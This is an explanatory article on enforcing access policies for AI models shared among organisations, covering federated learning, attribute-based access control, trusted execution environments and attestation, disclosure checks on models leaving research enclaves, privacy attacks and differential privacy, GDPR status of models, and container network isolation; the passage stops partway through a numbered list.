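# Enforcing access policies on shared AI models across collaborating organisations

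## Who shares a model, what they may do with it, and where rules can be enforced

Anyone who has a usable copy of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it and change it. Organisations that train, host or use a model together therefore tend to want a say in what the others do with it. They write an access policy, which sets out who may do what with the model or its training data, and under which conditions. Enforcing these rules on a machine that belongs to somebody else is harder than writing them.

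For example, three hospitals might want a model to detect a rare cancer on scans, but none has seen enough cases to train one alone. A software firm supplies the training code, and a university computing centre hosts the trained model so that doctors can send in a scan and get back a probability without ever seeing the model's weights. Each request, together with its answer, is called a query.

Similar arrangements exist. In the Cancer AI Alliance, four US cancer centres train models on records from over a million patients, according to the launch announcement by Dana-Farber, one of the four. Companies including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA provide money and technical help. Fred Hutch (2026), another member, describes a project to predict which patients with advanced cancer need early radiation to protect their bones. Its researchers first choose a model structure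 using their own data, then send the model to the other centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and returns the new weights. A central component merges the weights and sends the updated model out again. Once the model predicts well on cases it has seen, the centres test it on the 30% they held back.

This is federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own data and shares only model updates. The server usually merges the updates by averaging them, weighted by the number of records each participant holds. Suppose the three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, and after a round of local training their values for one model weight are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The merged value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.26. The server does the same for every other weight, and the next round begins. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in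 Healthcare* (2026) warns that the updates themselves can leak information, so federated learning is not private by default.

### Roles and conflicts

The hospitals in the example are data owners and, if their contract says so, joint model owners, while the firm keeps its rights in the code. The computing centre is the host, and the doctors who send in scans are users. One organisation can fill several roles. A hospital becomes a data owner again whenever one of its doctors sends a patient's scan to the computing centre, even long after training has ended.

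*Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a post by NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this situation, describes distrust among three parties. The model owner fears that the host's administrators will copy the weights. The host fears that the code it runs for others is malicious. The data owner trusts neither of them, since the host could look at the records during processing and the model owner could misuse them.

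That account leaves out competition between the partners, which may well be the sharpest conflict in the hospital example. A hospital that contributed a tenth of the scans could adapt the shared model to its own patients and license the result to a chain of clinics. Commercial partners make this worse. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) treats strict separation between studies as a prerequisite for protecting each organisation's intellectual property, so that participants in one project cannot access the proprietary outputs of another.

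### Four permissions

People often speak of "access" to a model as if it were one thing. An agreement between partners has to settle at least four:

- **To query** the model, which means sending inputs and receiving answers.
- **To fine-tune** it, that is, to train it further on new data. Fine-tuning produces a derived model. It does not require a copy of the weights, because the host can run the training job and keep the result.
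- **To hold the weights** in usable form.
- **To pass on a derived model** to someone outside the agreement.

Whoever holds the weights also has the other three in practice, whatever the contract says. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access and update safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune it, remove its safety mechanisms and redistribute it without the developer knowing. Hosting doesn't fully prevent copying either, because a user who can send enough queries can train an imitation on the answers.

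Derived models cause confusion partly because they need not be complete models. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four centres in 2026 to combine fine-tuned "LoRA adapters" for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, to match patients to clinical trials, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves an existing table of weights W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. The adapter is useless without the base model, so partners can allow a hospital to share its adapter while forbidding it to share the base. However, the adapter is the part that learned from that hospital's patients, so the data owner may object to sharing it even if the model owner does not.

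Suppose the partners in the example agree on the following:

| Party | Query | Fine-tune | Hold the weights | Pass on a derived model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | Yes, for its own patients | Yes, on its own records | During training rounds only | With the other two hospitals' consent |
| Software firm | On artificial test scans | No | No | No |
| Computing centre | For maintenance tests | No | Encrypted copy only | No |
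| Visiting researcher | For one approved study | No | No | No |

Two of these entries are much harder to enforce than they look. Federated training of the kind Fred Hutch describes sends the updated model to every participant, and nothing in the procedure makes a hospital delete its copy after the last round. The computing centre can run an encrypted model only after something on its premises decrypts the weights.

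### Where a rule can be enforced

Contracts come first because they settle who owns what and who pays for a breach. The NCI network, for instance, has been drafting a member agreement, a transactional agreement and bylaws. A contract can deter a partner with a reputation to lose, but any signatory willing to risk a lawsuit can break it, and it does not bind a third party who obtains the weights without signing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's openly released models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

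An identity system can stop people whom the partners have not approved. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) distinguish its two jobs in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. Authentication checks that someone is entitled to the identity they present, and authorisation decides what that person may do. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns people to roles such as "radiologist", and each role carries a fixed set of privileges. This works until the rules depend on several things at once and the number of roles multiplies, which Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". Three hospitals, four jobs and five studies give 60 combinations, and one more yes-or-no condition, such as recent privacy training, doubles them to 120.

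Attribute-based access control evaluates a rule at the moment of each request, using attributes of the person, the object and the circumstances. For the shared model, a rule might permit a query if the requester works for a partner hospital, is on a study approved for the model, and has completed privacy training in the past year. The rule names no individual, so a new radiologist gains access as soon as their hospital records the right attributes, and nobody at the other hospitals needs to add an account. However, every partner relies on the others' record-keeping, and an administrator at any one hospital could let in an outsider by recording false attributes. The partners also need a common vocabulary. In one of the guide's examples, one organisation's "Job Lead" is another's "Task Lead", and someone has to maintain the mapping between them.

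Network rules can stop outsiders from reaching the model and can block a bulk transfer of weights to an unlisted address, but they leave much unchecked. For example, a firewall that admits a hospital's computers cannot identify which study a query belongs to. The network's administrator can also override the rules, and in the example that person works for the host.

A gateway, which is a server between users and hosted models, allows finer control because it checks identity and permission on each request. This makes it a natural enforcement point, meaning a component that every request must pass through and that can refuse it. Hu and colleagues separate enforcing from deciding. When a doctor's query arrives, the policy enforcement point holds it and requests a decision from a policy decision point. The decision point fetches the attributes it needs from a policy information point, evaluates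 the rules and returns its decision, and the enforcement point forwards or rejects the query. The enforcement and decision points can run in different places, so partners who distrust each other could operate the decision point jointly and leave only enforcement to the host. But a dishonest administrator at the computing centre could still switch off the enforcement point, or bypass the gateway and copy the weights from disk.

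Some schemes build the lock into the model itself. The simplest train the model to perform badly, or to refuse, unless the prompt contains a secret password. This can stop a casual user who lacks the password, but *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that an adversary who can fine-tune the model can restore the locked behaviour without it. Other schemes lock the weights with a numerical key, but even authorised fine-tuning changes the locked values and weakens the lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes confining all authorised updates to a small set of high-impact weights that serve as the key. In its tests on models that classify images and text, fine-tuning with the key worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy without the key fell to nearly random. The scheme might therefore suit the hospitals' cancer detector, but the results do not carry over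 to models that generate text, for which the paper predicts the key will be less stable.

Hardware is the last of the six places where rules can be enforced, and the only one aimed specifically at the host. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A TEE that protects a single program is usually called a hardware enclave. A TEE can stop the computing centre's administrators from reading the weights or the patients' scans while the model runs. The slowdown has become small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts it at under 7% for answering queries with an 8-billion-parameter language model on NVIDIA's protected graphics processors, and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

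TEEs shift trust to the chip maker, which could override the protection, and partners cannot rule out a hidden back door. Someone with physical access to the machine could possibly override it too. Allen and colleagues explain that server processors now encrypt memory in a way that turns identical contents into identical ciphertext. This is fast enough for terabytes of memory, but it made possible an attack named TEE.Fail, in which the attacker taps the connection between processor and memory. Partners who rent a TEE therefore still rely on the host to keep the machine physically secure. An earlier design flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets with software alone.

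Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker, but it is too slow for most organisations to use. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Allen and colleagues report that, with a leading framework for this, a 7-billion-parameter language model takes roughly five minutes to produce each token, or word fragment.

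### One attestation, from challenge to key

A TEE is of little use to the hospitals unless they can check remotely that the computing centre is using one. Remote attestation gives them evidence, signed by the hardware, of which software runs inside the TEE. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. The machine being checked is the attester, the service that checks its evidence is the verifier, and the party that acts on the result is the relying party. The paper's reference use cases include protecting a machine-learning model from the owner of the device it runs on.

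First, the hospitals encrypt the model's weights, give the computing centre the encrypted file and keep the key. They also record reference values, which are fingerprints of the software they trust. The sequence below follows Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, except that the key it releases decrypts a model instead of a software package.

1. The computing centre starts a virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor measures each trusted component as it loads, in effect taking its fingerprint.
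2. A small program in the virtual machine, the attestation agent, asks the hospitals' key broker for the key. The broker is the relying party.
3. The broker answers with a challenge. This typically includes a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
4. The agent returns evidence containing the measurements and the nonce, signed with a key that belongs to the hardware. Because the nonce is new, the computing centre cannot replay evidence from last month, when the machine may have been in better order.
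5. The broker forwards the evidence to the verifier, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. If the result satisfies the hospitals' policy, the broker fetches the model key, encrypts it so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it.
7. The agent recovers the key inside protected memory, the virtual machine decrypts the weights there, and the model begins to answer queries.

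If the evidence fails at step 5, the weights remain unreadable. By default, the open-source broker described in NVIDIA's *Attestation* also denies any request without valid evidence.

Security depends heavily on who runs the broker and the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter the policy or the reference values compromises the whole process. If the computing centre ran both services, it would be approving its own machine, and if one hospital ran them alone, that hospital could release the key to itself. Attestation shows only that the expected software is running. If that software has a flaw that exposes patient data, running it in a genuine TEE will not prevent the exposure. Attestation also cannot stop the computing centre from declining to run the machine.

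### Ordinary practice: one compliant cloud

Organisations usually collaborate without most of this machinery, by pooling their data in one cloud environment that meets the legal requirements for health records. In the United States, those requirements come mainly from a law called HIPAA. The three hospitals would upload their records to shared storage, train the model in the same environment, and give accounts to approved staff.

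The security controls are standard products. One AWS design for health AI puts the whole environment inside an isolated private network and adds access control, encryption and logs that nobody can alter. For hospitals moving existing systems, AWS recommends encryption keys that the customer manages, private connections for copying data, and a central record of network traffic. Partners who prefer separate accounts can link individual services across them through an AWS connection service that checks identity and encrypts traffic on each link. AWS secures the underlying infrastructure and supplies the tools, but the customer has to apply them.

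This may be enough for partners who trust one another and their provider, and it is far simpler to run than anything described above. Without that trust, it has several weaknesses. The records leave the hospitals, so each hospital depends on whoever administers the shared environment. Encryption covers stored files and network traffic, but a conventional system holds data and weights unencrypted in memory during processing, where TEEs would protect them. The trained model is stored with everything else, so any account with permission to read the file can download it, and the log records the download but does not prevent it.

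## Research enclaves: why a trained model needs different checks from a table of data

Health services and statistical agencies have long let outsiders analyse records without downloading them. They keep the records in a data enclave, admit approved researchers to work there, and have staff check every result before it leaves. In the UK, this is usually called a trusted research environment. It relies on staff, procedures and ordinary access controls, and is unrelated to a trusted execution environment, which relies on a special processor.

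DARE UK, a publicly funded programme on research with sensitive data, describes these enclaves and their problems with AI in *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). In its account, a project must serve the public interest, and its researchers must complete training and sign a declaration. Staff then select only the records the project needs and replace names with codes. The researchers can log in from their own laptops, but they have no internet access inside the enclave and can't copy and paste out of it. To take out a graph or a table, they submit a request, and a member of staff checks the output for personal information, a step statisticians call disclosure control.

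If the three hospitals in the cancer example set up such an enclave, a researcher from one of them could analyse all 10,000 scans without receiving a copy of any. All three hospitals would have to trust the enclave's operator, which would hold their records and decide what could leave the enclave.

### How a checker reads a table

Suppose a researcher asks to release these counts of cancer patients, split by age and by whether their records mention alcohol dependence:

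| Age | Alcohol dependence | No alcohol dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 14 | 61 | 75 |
| 50 to 69 | 22 | 118 | 140 |
| 70 to 79 | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| 80 and over | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Enclaves usually set a minimum count for each cell. If the minimum is five, the checker rejects this table because of the single patient aged 70 to 79. A second table that split the same group by postcode would reveal that patient's postcode. Deleting the 1 doesn't help, because anyone can recover it from the rest of the row (48 − 47 = 1).

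The bottom row has a different problem. The count of nine is above the minimum, but the zero beside it means that every patient over 80 in the study has alcohol dependence. Anyone who knows that their 84-year-old neighbour took part can learn from the table that the neighbour has alcohol dependence. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, call this class disclosure.

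Merging the two oldest groups solves both problems, since the new row contains 10 and 47. The checker also has to remember what the enclave has released before. If an earlier table gave the counts for patients aged 70 to 79, a reader could subtract them from the merged row to recover the other group's counts.

Much of this checking is routine enough to automate. SACRO, a UK project on the semi-automated checking of research outputs, built free software that tests tables, plots and statistical models before a researcher requests their release. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents it as an aid to human checkers, not a replacement. DARE UK roughly estimates that 90% of outputs need only a very simple approval, 9% some human review, and 1% an expert statistician.

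### What the checker cannot see in a model

Researchers increasingly want to take trained models out of the enclave, because a model that predicts cancer is of little use to a clinic if it has to stay inside. A few models are similar enough to tables that the checks used for tables still work. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a checker with enough time could confirm that no group contains just one person. But a random forest combines many such trees, each built on a partial view of the data, and a patient may be the only one who falls into a particular combination of groups, even if every group is large. Neural networks are even harder to check because they have no groups to count, only weights, often millions of them. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities*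 (2021) warns that a model isn't shown to be safe just because a checker sees nothing disclosive in it.

Some models contain patient records outright. A k-nearest-neighbours model makes predictions by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store all of their records. A support vector machine stores some of them. Even a simple regression model can contain records by accident, because a standard function in the statistical language R saves the training data in the model file by default. A checker who knows the software can catch these cases.

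Memorisation is harder to detect. A model has memorised a record when its answers depend on that particular record and not just on the general pattern. Memorisation often results from overfitting, where the model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases.

Memorisation matters because people can query a model in ways that nobody foresaw, whereas a checker can read every figure in a table. DARE UK demonstrates the difference with a cancer-risk model trained on 200 invented patients, one of them a Member of Parliament. An attacker knows from public sources that the politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma, but doesn't know their weight category or blood pressure. There are four weight categories and five levels of blood pressure, so the attacker queries the model with all 20 combinations. One combination gets a response with 93.8% confidence, and the next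 highest is 57.7%. The correct combination gets the highest confidence because that exact record was in the training data. Using a model to fill in a missing part of someone's record is called attribute inference. The attack would have been less likely to succeed if the training set had been much larger.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can be just as harmful. If everyone in the training data had cancer, proving that the politician was among them reveals the diagnosis.

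The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is one of the strongest methods for inferring whether a person's record was used to train a model. The attacker trains perhaps 100 "shadow" models on similar data to imitate the target model, some with the person's record and some without it. Suppose the shadow models trained with the record give the correct diagnosis a probability of around 0.97, and those trained without it give around 0.70. If the target model gives 0.96, the record was probably in its training data.

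Researchers often score such attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member of the training data above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. However, an attack that identified 10 patients out of 10,000 with certainty, and guessed about the rest, would also score about 0.5. A checker who rejects a table because of one unsafe cell could hardly accept a model that exposes 10 patients. DARE UK therefore advises enclaves to check also how many members an attack identifies while wrongly labelling very few non-members as members.

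### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance what any such attack can achieve. It is a property of the training procedure, not of the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

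Under differential privacy, including one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is e, or about 2.72. An attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that a patient was in the data can then reach at most 73% (2.72 / 3.72), however they study the model. With ε = 0.1 the limit is about 52%. With ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is almost no limit, although real attacks may fall well short of it. An example settings file from DARE UK nevertheless sets 10 as the *minimum* ε for support vector machines, so a model could pass that check with almost no mathematical guarantee.

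Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. DARE UK found that achieving an acceptable privacy guarantee typically reduces accuracy too much. For federated learning, it cites evidence that ordinary measures against overfitting can offer a better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

The guarantee also weakens for groups. For five people together, ε = 1 becomes ε = 5, and the factor rises from 2.72 to about 148. The same applies to one patient with five scans if the developers count each scan as a separate record. Differential privacy also does little to prevent class disclosure, which by definition concerns a whole group.

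### The tests that GRAIMATTER and SACRO ran and built

The DARE UK project GRAIMATTER produced these recommendations. Earlier interviews with 14 UK enclaves and 6 elsewhere had found that none had a mature process for checking models. The project team used public tables of health records to investigate which models leak.

The researchers divided each dataset into three equal parts and trained models on one of them. They covered seven types of model, including decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, with between 12 and 3,840 combinations of settings for each type. They then attacked the trained models in four scenarios. In three, the attacker builds a shadow model from held-back records, synthetic records or an unrelated breast-cancer dataset. In the fourth, the "worst case", the attacker gets the real model's answers for patients already labelled as members or non-members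 of the training data, and trains an attack on half of them. An attacker with that much information would have no need to attack the model, but enclaves can use the scenario to estimate a rough upper limit on the risk, including from attacks that don't exist yet.

The team ran 1,066,950 experiments. On average, the worst-case attack gave the highest estimates of risk, and it flagged many models that the shadow attacks had missed. A model's settings did not determine whether it was safe. Many random forests with identical settings were immune to attack on one dataset (an AUC of 0.5) and completely exposed on another (1.0). Staff therefore have to attack each model before they release it, and cannot rely on a list of approved types.

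DARE UK recommends the following checks:

1. Staff hold back some records and never give them to the researchers, because an attack needs known non-members for comparison.
2. The researchers hand over the model, the training code and a description of the inputs.
3. Staff test the model on the held-back records. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it has probably overfitted.
4. They compare file sizes. A model should usually be far smaller than its training data, although some large neural networks are exceptions.
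5. They read the code for signs that someone has hidden data in the model, and run the simulated attacks.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that automates much of this. It wraps familiar training functions to warn researchers about risky settings. The enclave keeps its limits in a file that researchers can't edit. In DARE UK's example of such a file, each group in a decision tree must contain at least five records, whereas the standard software allows one. This limit is much like the minimum cell count for a table.

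The wrapper also saves a copy of the model straight after training and compares it with the version the researcher later submits. In one of the project's test cases, someone trained a model with a minimum group size of 2 and then changed the recorded setting to 10. The recorded settings looked safe, but the software detected the change and recommended against release.

For attribute inference, SACRO-ML reports the attacker's success rate on people in the training data divided by the success rate on other people. If an attacker can correctly fill in blood pressure for 30% of the patients in the training data but only 20% of other patients, the ratio is 1.5. Any useful model allows some inferences about people in general, so Smith and colleagues treat only a ratio above 1 as a leak.

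GRAIMATTER left out images and models adapted from ones trained elsewhere, so its results cover neither the hospitals' cancer detector nor an adapter for a medical language model. It isn't clear what membership means for a scan, since changing one pixel technically produces a different record. The team searched the literature and found no example of a data breach from a trained model, so in 2022 the evidence for these checks came from simulated attacks.

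### Tests and guidance since 2025

Attacking every model takes a lot of computation, because LiRA alone may require training 100 others. Preen and Smith, who both worked on GRAIMATTER, looked for ways to screen out bad models with less computation. They ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, tree-based model type and settings, across six datasets.

They found that the amount of risk varies with the data, but the ranking of settings from riskiest to safest stays similar. Simple rules learned from one dataset of intensive-care patients identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the other five datasets with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the type of model. Calling every setting safe would be 80% accurate. Avoiding the risky settings reduced model performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the model's best AUC by 0.005 and the attack's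 by 0.13.

Preen and Smith also adapted the rules for tables, such as minimum counts and class disclosure, to trained trees. Models that failed the combined check were almost always somewhat vulnerable to LiRA. But some models that passed were vulnerable too, so an enclave can use the check to reject a model but not to certify one as safe.

It is less clear how serious the vulnerabilities were. When the false positive rate was limited to 0.01, only 451 of the 73,600 attacks identified significantly more members than chance would, and at 0.001 only 97 did. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a strict test may miss real leaks in the smaller datasets. With fewer than 1,200 patients, a rate of 0.001 allows at most one false positive. The results were almost always significant on another measure, which compares the records the attack rated most and least likely to be members.

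Guidance has moved towards sorting models by risk. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups them by the kind of output they produce. For models that store records, it suggests either anonymising the training data or letting trusted users query the model without releasing it. Models in other groups need to be tested with simulated attacks. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, covers a project from design to release, with 28 recommendations ranked as "must", "should" or "could". It sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so that a low-risk model does not need the full set of checks.

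A lack of expertise may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of guidance. In workshops described in Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report*, most researchers were unaware of the risks their models posed, and data owners felt unable to judge AI projects and relied on the enclave for advice.

### Releasing the weights or answering queries

An enclave that approves a model can release the weights or host the model and answer queries. Releasing the weights lets other researchers reproduce and build on the work. It also lets an attacker inspect the weights and run as many queries as they like, so the model itself has to be safe. Making it safe, for example by adding noise or using simpler decision trees, may reduce its accuracy.

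An enclave that hosts a model instead of releasing it can use a more accurate one that would fail the attack tests, if it controls queries well. DARE UK suggests restricting who may query the model and how often, and having an outside party test the restrictions. Someone has to pay for the service for as long as people need the model. DARE UK also considers giving users the model inside software that enforces the limits on their own machines, but warns that such limits are much easier to hack than those of a secure web service.

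The attack on the politician took only 20 queries, which a busy clinic could send in a morning, so a cap low enough to stop it could also block normal use. Restricting the inputs would work better against that attack. DARE UK mentions accepting only data linked to real patients, which would have excluded 19 of the attacker's 20 combinations because they matched no real person. In the hospital example, the computing centre could accept scans only from the hospitals' own record systems, although a user with access to many real patients' scans could still build an imitation of the model.

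The hospitals could use this option only for outsiders such as the visiting researcher, because each hospital already received the weights during federated training. DARE UK recommends running the attack tests on federated models too.

### When a model counts as personal data

In the EU, leakage also determines whether the main privacy law, the GDPR, applies to the model itself. Some developers had hoped that it never would, on the grounds that weights are only numbers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, disagreed. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators have to judge each model separately, and a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant:

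- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment has to consider all the means that the responsible organisation, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use. Evidence that a model resists current attacks counts in its favour, so reports like those from SACRO-ML could help, though passing a test is not conclusive.

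If a hospital deploys a model that another organisation trained and that still contains personal data, regulators should ask whether the hospital checked that the training was lawful. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a truly anonymous model, even if the training broke the law. The GDPR still applies to any patient data that doctors send to the model.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July 2026, build on this with the example of a hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on its own ability to identify patients. But an organisation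 that processes data on another's behalf has to judge whether the data is personal from the other's perspective. So if the computing centre hosts the model on the hospitals' instructions and the hospitals could identify patients from it, the model would be personal data for the centre too, even if the centre's staff could not identify anyone.

Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* summarises the draft's three criteria. The data must contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person, no record that someone could link to the same person in another dataset, and nothing that supports a specific and meaningful inference. Data that meets all three is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The table of cancer patients would fail the first criterion because it includes a lone patient in their seventies, and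 would probably fail the third because of the row of nine.

A favourable assessment may not last. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* notes that the regulators expect AI, including AI agents, to make identifying people cheaper and faster. The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the court's approach into the GDPR, but the member states' version reportedly drops that change.

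### Dataset and model compared

| | Dataset | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grows with the number of records | Depends on the design, and is usually far smaller than the training data |
| Copying | Researchers can do their work without a copy | Many uses require a copy outside the enclave |
| What use reveals | A fixed set of results, which staff can check first | An answer to any input, including ones nobody foresaw |
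| How harm arises | Someone reads a record or links it to a person | Someone infers a record, or uses the model for a purpose the partners never approved |
| Revocation | The enclave closes an account | A host can refuse further queries, but a released copy keeps working |
| Claims on the result | Mainly patients and data owners | Also whoever wrote the code, designed the model or contributed to its training |

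A model is easier to steal than the dataset because it is smaller. If each of the 10,000 scans takes up 200 megabytes, the dataset comes to 2 terabytes. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

The two kinds of harm in the table can also occur together. DARE UK gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts which drug users are at risk of insolvency, so that researchers can help them. An employment agency, which never sees the records, queries the model about job candidates, works out from the answers who was in the training data, and rejects those people as drug users.

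Revocation is hard even when nobody has released anything. If a patient withdraws from a study, the enclave can delete their record and leave it out of every later analysis. But deletion doesn't remove the record's influence from a model already trained on it, and the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without that record. The same is true if a whole hospital leaves the partnership, because after many rounds of averaging, nobody can identify which part of the weights came from its patients.

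The competing claims can hinder the checks. To test a model, enclave staff need the weights, the training code and a description of how the model works, which a company may regard as trade secrets. DARE UK recommends that enclaves sign confidentiality agreements with researchers who are worried about disclosing them. The hospitals' software firm would then have to trust the enclave's staff with its code.

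## Network isolation between organisations: the Amsterdam data marketplace designs

A data enclave gives one operator every partner's records. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands eScience Center have worked on an alternative called a digital data marketplace. Each organisation keeps its data and software on its own machines, and the network between organisations allows only the connections that an approved transaction needs. Despite the name, the partners don't have to pay each other.

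Participants can share two kinds of asset, data and software. In the hospital example, the hospitals would contribute scans and the firm its training code. A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is the output of one transaction that other partners then want to use in another. The group's early work, on networks, mostly doesn't address this problem, but its later system, Mahiru, has rules for it.

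### From an agreement to a list of connections

The designs run each party's part of a transaction in a container, a package that holds a program and whatever it needs to run. Containers on one machine share its operating system but have separate files and network connections. An administrator can link containers on different machines with an overlay, a virtual network that runs on top of the physical one.

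Suppose hospital A wants the firm's software to process its scans at the computing centre. Shakeri, Veen and Grosso (2020), in *Evaluation of Container Overlays for Secure Data Sharing*, describe how a marketplace would handle the request:

1. The request states which data and software the hospital needs, where the processing will happen, and who receives the output.
2. A matching module compares the request with the agreements the partners have already made, which they write in a standard vocabulary called Open Digital Rights Language. If no agreement fits, the module rejects the request.
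3. A translator converts the request into a list of containers and a list of data flows. Here, scans and software flow to the computing centre, and results flow back to the hospital.
4. The system creates a container for each party on that party's own machine and permits the listed flows.
5. The containers exchange the data, and the hospital receives the output.

The resulting network rules are simple. A typical rule allows containers labelled "organisation A" to accept traffic only from containers labelled "organisation B", and does not mention scans, models or purposes.

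Partners with many agreements need many such rules, and checking them could slow the network down. Shakeri, van Noort and Grosso (2019), in *Scalability of Container Overlays for Policy Enforcement in Digital Marketplaces*, tested this with two popular overlay products, Cilium and Calico. They used three virtual machines on separate physical machines, joined by 10-gigabit links. One managed the cluster, and the other two exchanged test traffic for 300 seconds at a time. The researchers ordered the rules so that only the last one matched the traffic, which is the worst case for software that checks them in order. Adding rules still made little difference to speed. Calico, which checks rules in order, slowed slightly more than Cilium, which looks them up in a table.

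Adding containers had a much larger effect. Going from one to forty pods (the units in which the cluster software, Kubernetes, runs containers) cut throughput by around 50% with both products. For TCP, the protocol most applications use to transfer data reliably, the drop was 1.2 gigabits per second with Calico and 1.0 with Cilium. Shakeri and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck at the managing machine. Each virtual machine had only one processor core, so hospitals with larger servers might lose much less. But the set-up performed worst with many containers running at once, which will often happen in a marketplace that gives every transaction its own containers.

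### One network for each transaction

The 2020 study compares three ways to assign containers to overlay networks. In the first, all transactions share one overlay, with filters between the containers. In the second, each transaction has its own overlay. In the third, transactions share an overlay if they involve the same organisations and the same organisation requested them.

Shakeri and colleagues considered what an attacker could do after taking over one container. They analysed the designs and did not carry out the attacks. In this table, "high" means good protection:

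| Attack from a hijacked container | One shared overlay | One per group | One per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting other containers' traffic by faking local network addresses | High | High | High |
| Spreading malware to other transactions | Low | Medium | High |
| Flooding other transactions with low-level network traffic | Low | Medium | High |
| Flooding other transactions' applications with requests | High | High | High |

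The researchers then submitted 10 to 50 transactions at once on three servers, with each data flow carrying one gigabyte of traffic. Separate overlays took the longest to set up. They were also slightly slower overall than a shared overlay for transactions involving a trusted third party. They were faster for simpler transactions, probably in part because of how the container software scheduled the jobs. The grouped arrangement appeared to take about half as long as the shared one, mainly because it ran on more machines. Since the real differences were small, the researchers recommend one overlay per transaction in most cases.

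The ratings leave out a drawback of that choice. To run several overlays on the same machines, the researchers had to use a different container manager, Docker Swarm, which couldn't filter traffic within an overlay. The arrangement therefore protects transactions from outsiders better than it protects the parties to a transaction from each other. If hospital A and the firm both send assets to the computing centre because they don't trust each other, their containers share an overlay and could presumably contact each other directly.

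### A switch for each organisation

Kubernetes and Docker Swarm also rely on a managing machine that controls connections across the whole cluster. This is a serious problem for organisations that distrust one another, because whoever runs that machine can change how everyone's containers are connected.

The Amsterdam group's answer was to give each organisation its own programmable switch. P4 is a language for programming how a switch handles each packet of data. In the group's prototype, the switch is a program on an ordinary server, and only the organisation's own administrator can change its rules. Suppose hospital B requests a dataset from hospital A:

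1. B's administration software sends the request to A's, which looks it up in A's own policy store.
2. If the request complies, A generates a connection ID, a number that identifies this connection.
3. A creates a container for the data, at first with no network access, and then attaches it to A's switch.
4. A adds two rules to the switch. One lets packets from B with this connection ID reach the container, and the other lets replies out.
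5. A sends the ID to B, which creates its own container and adds two matching rules to its own switch.

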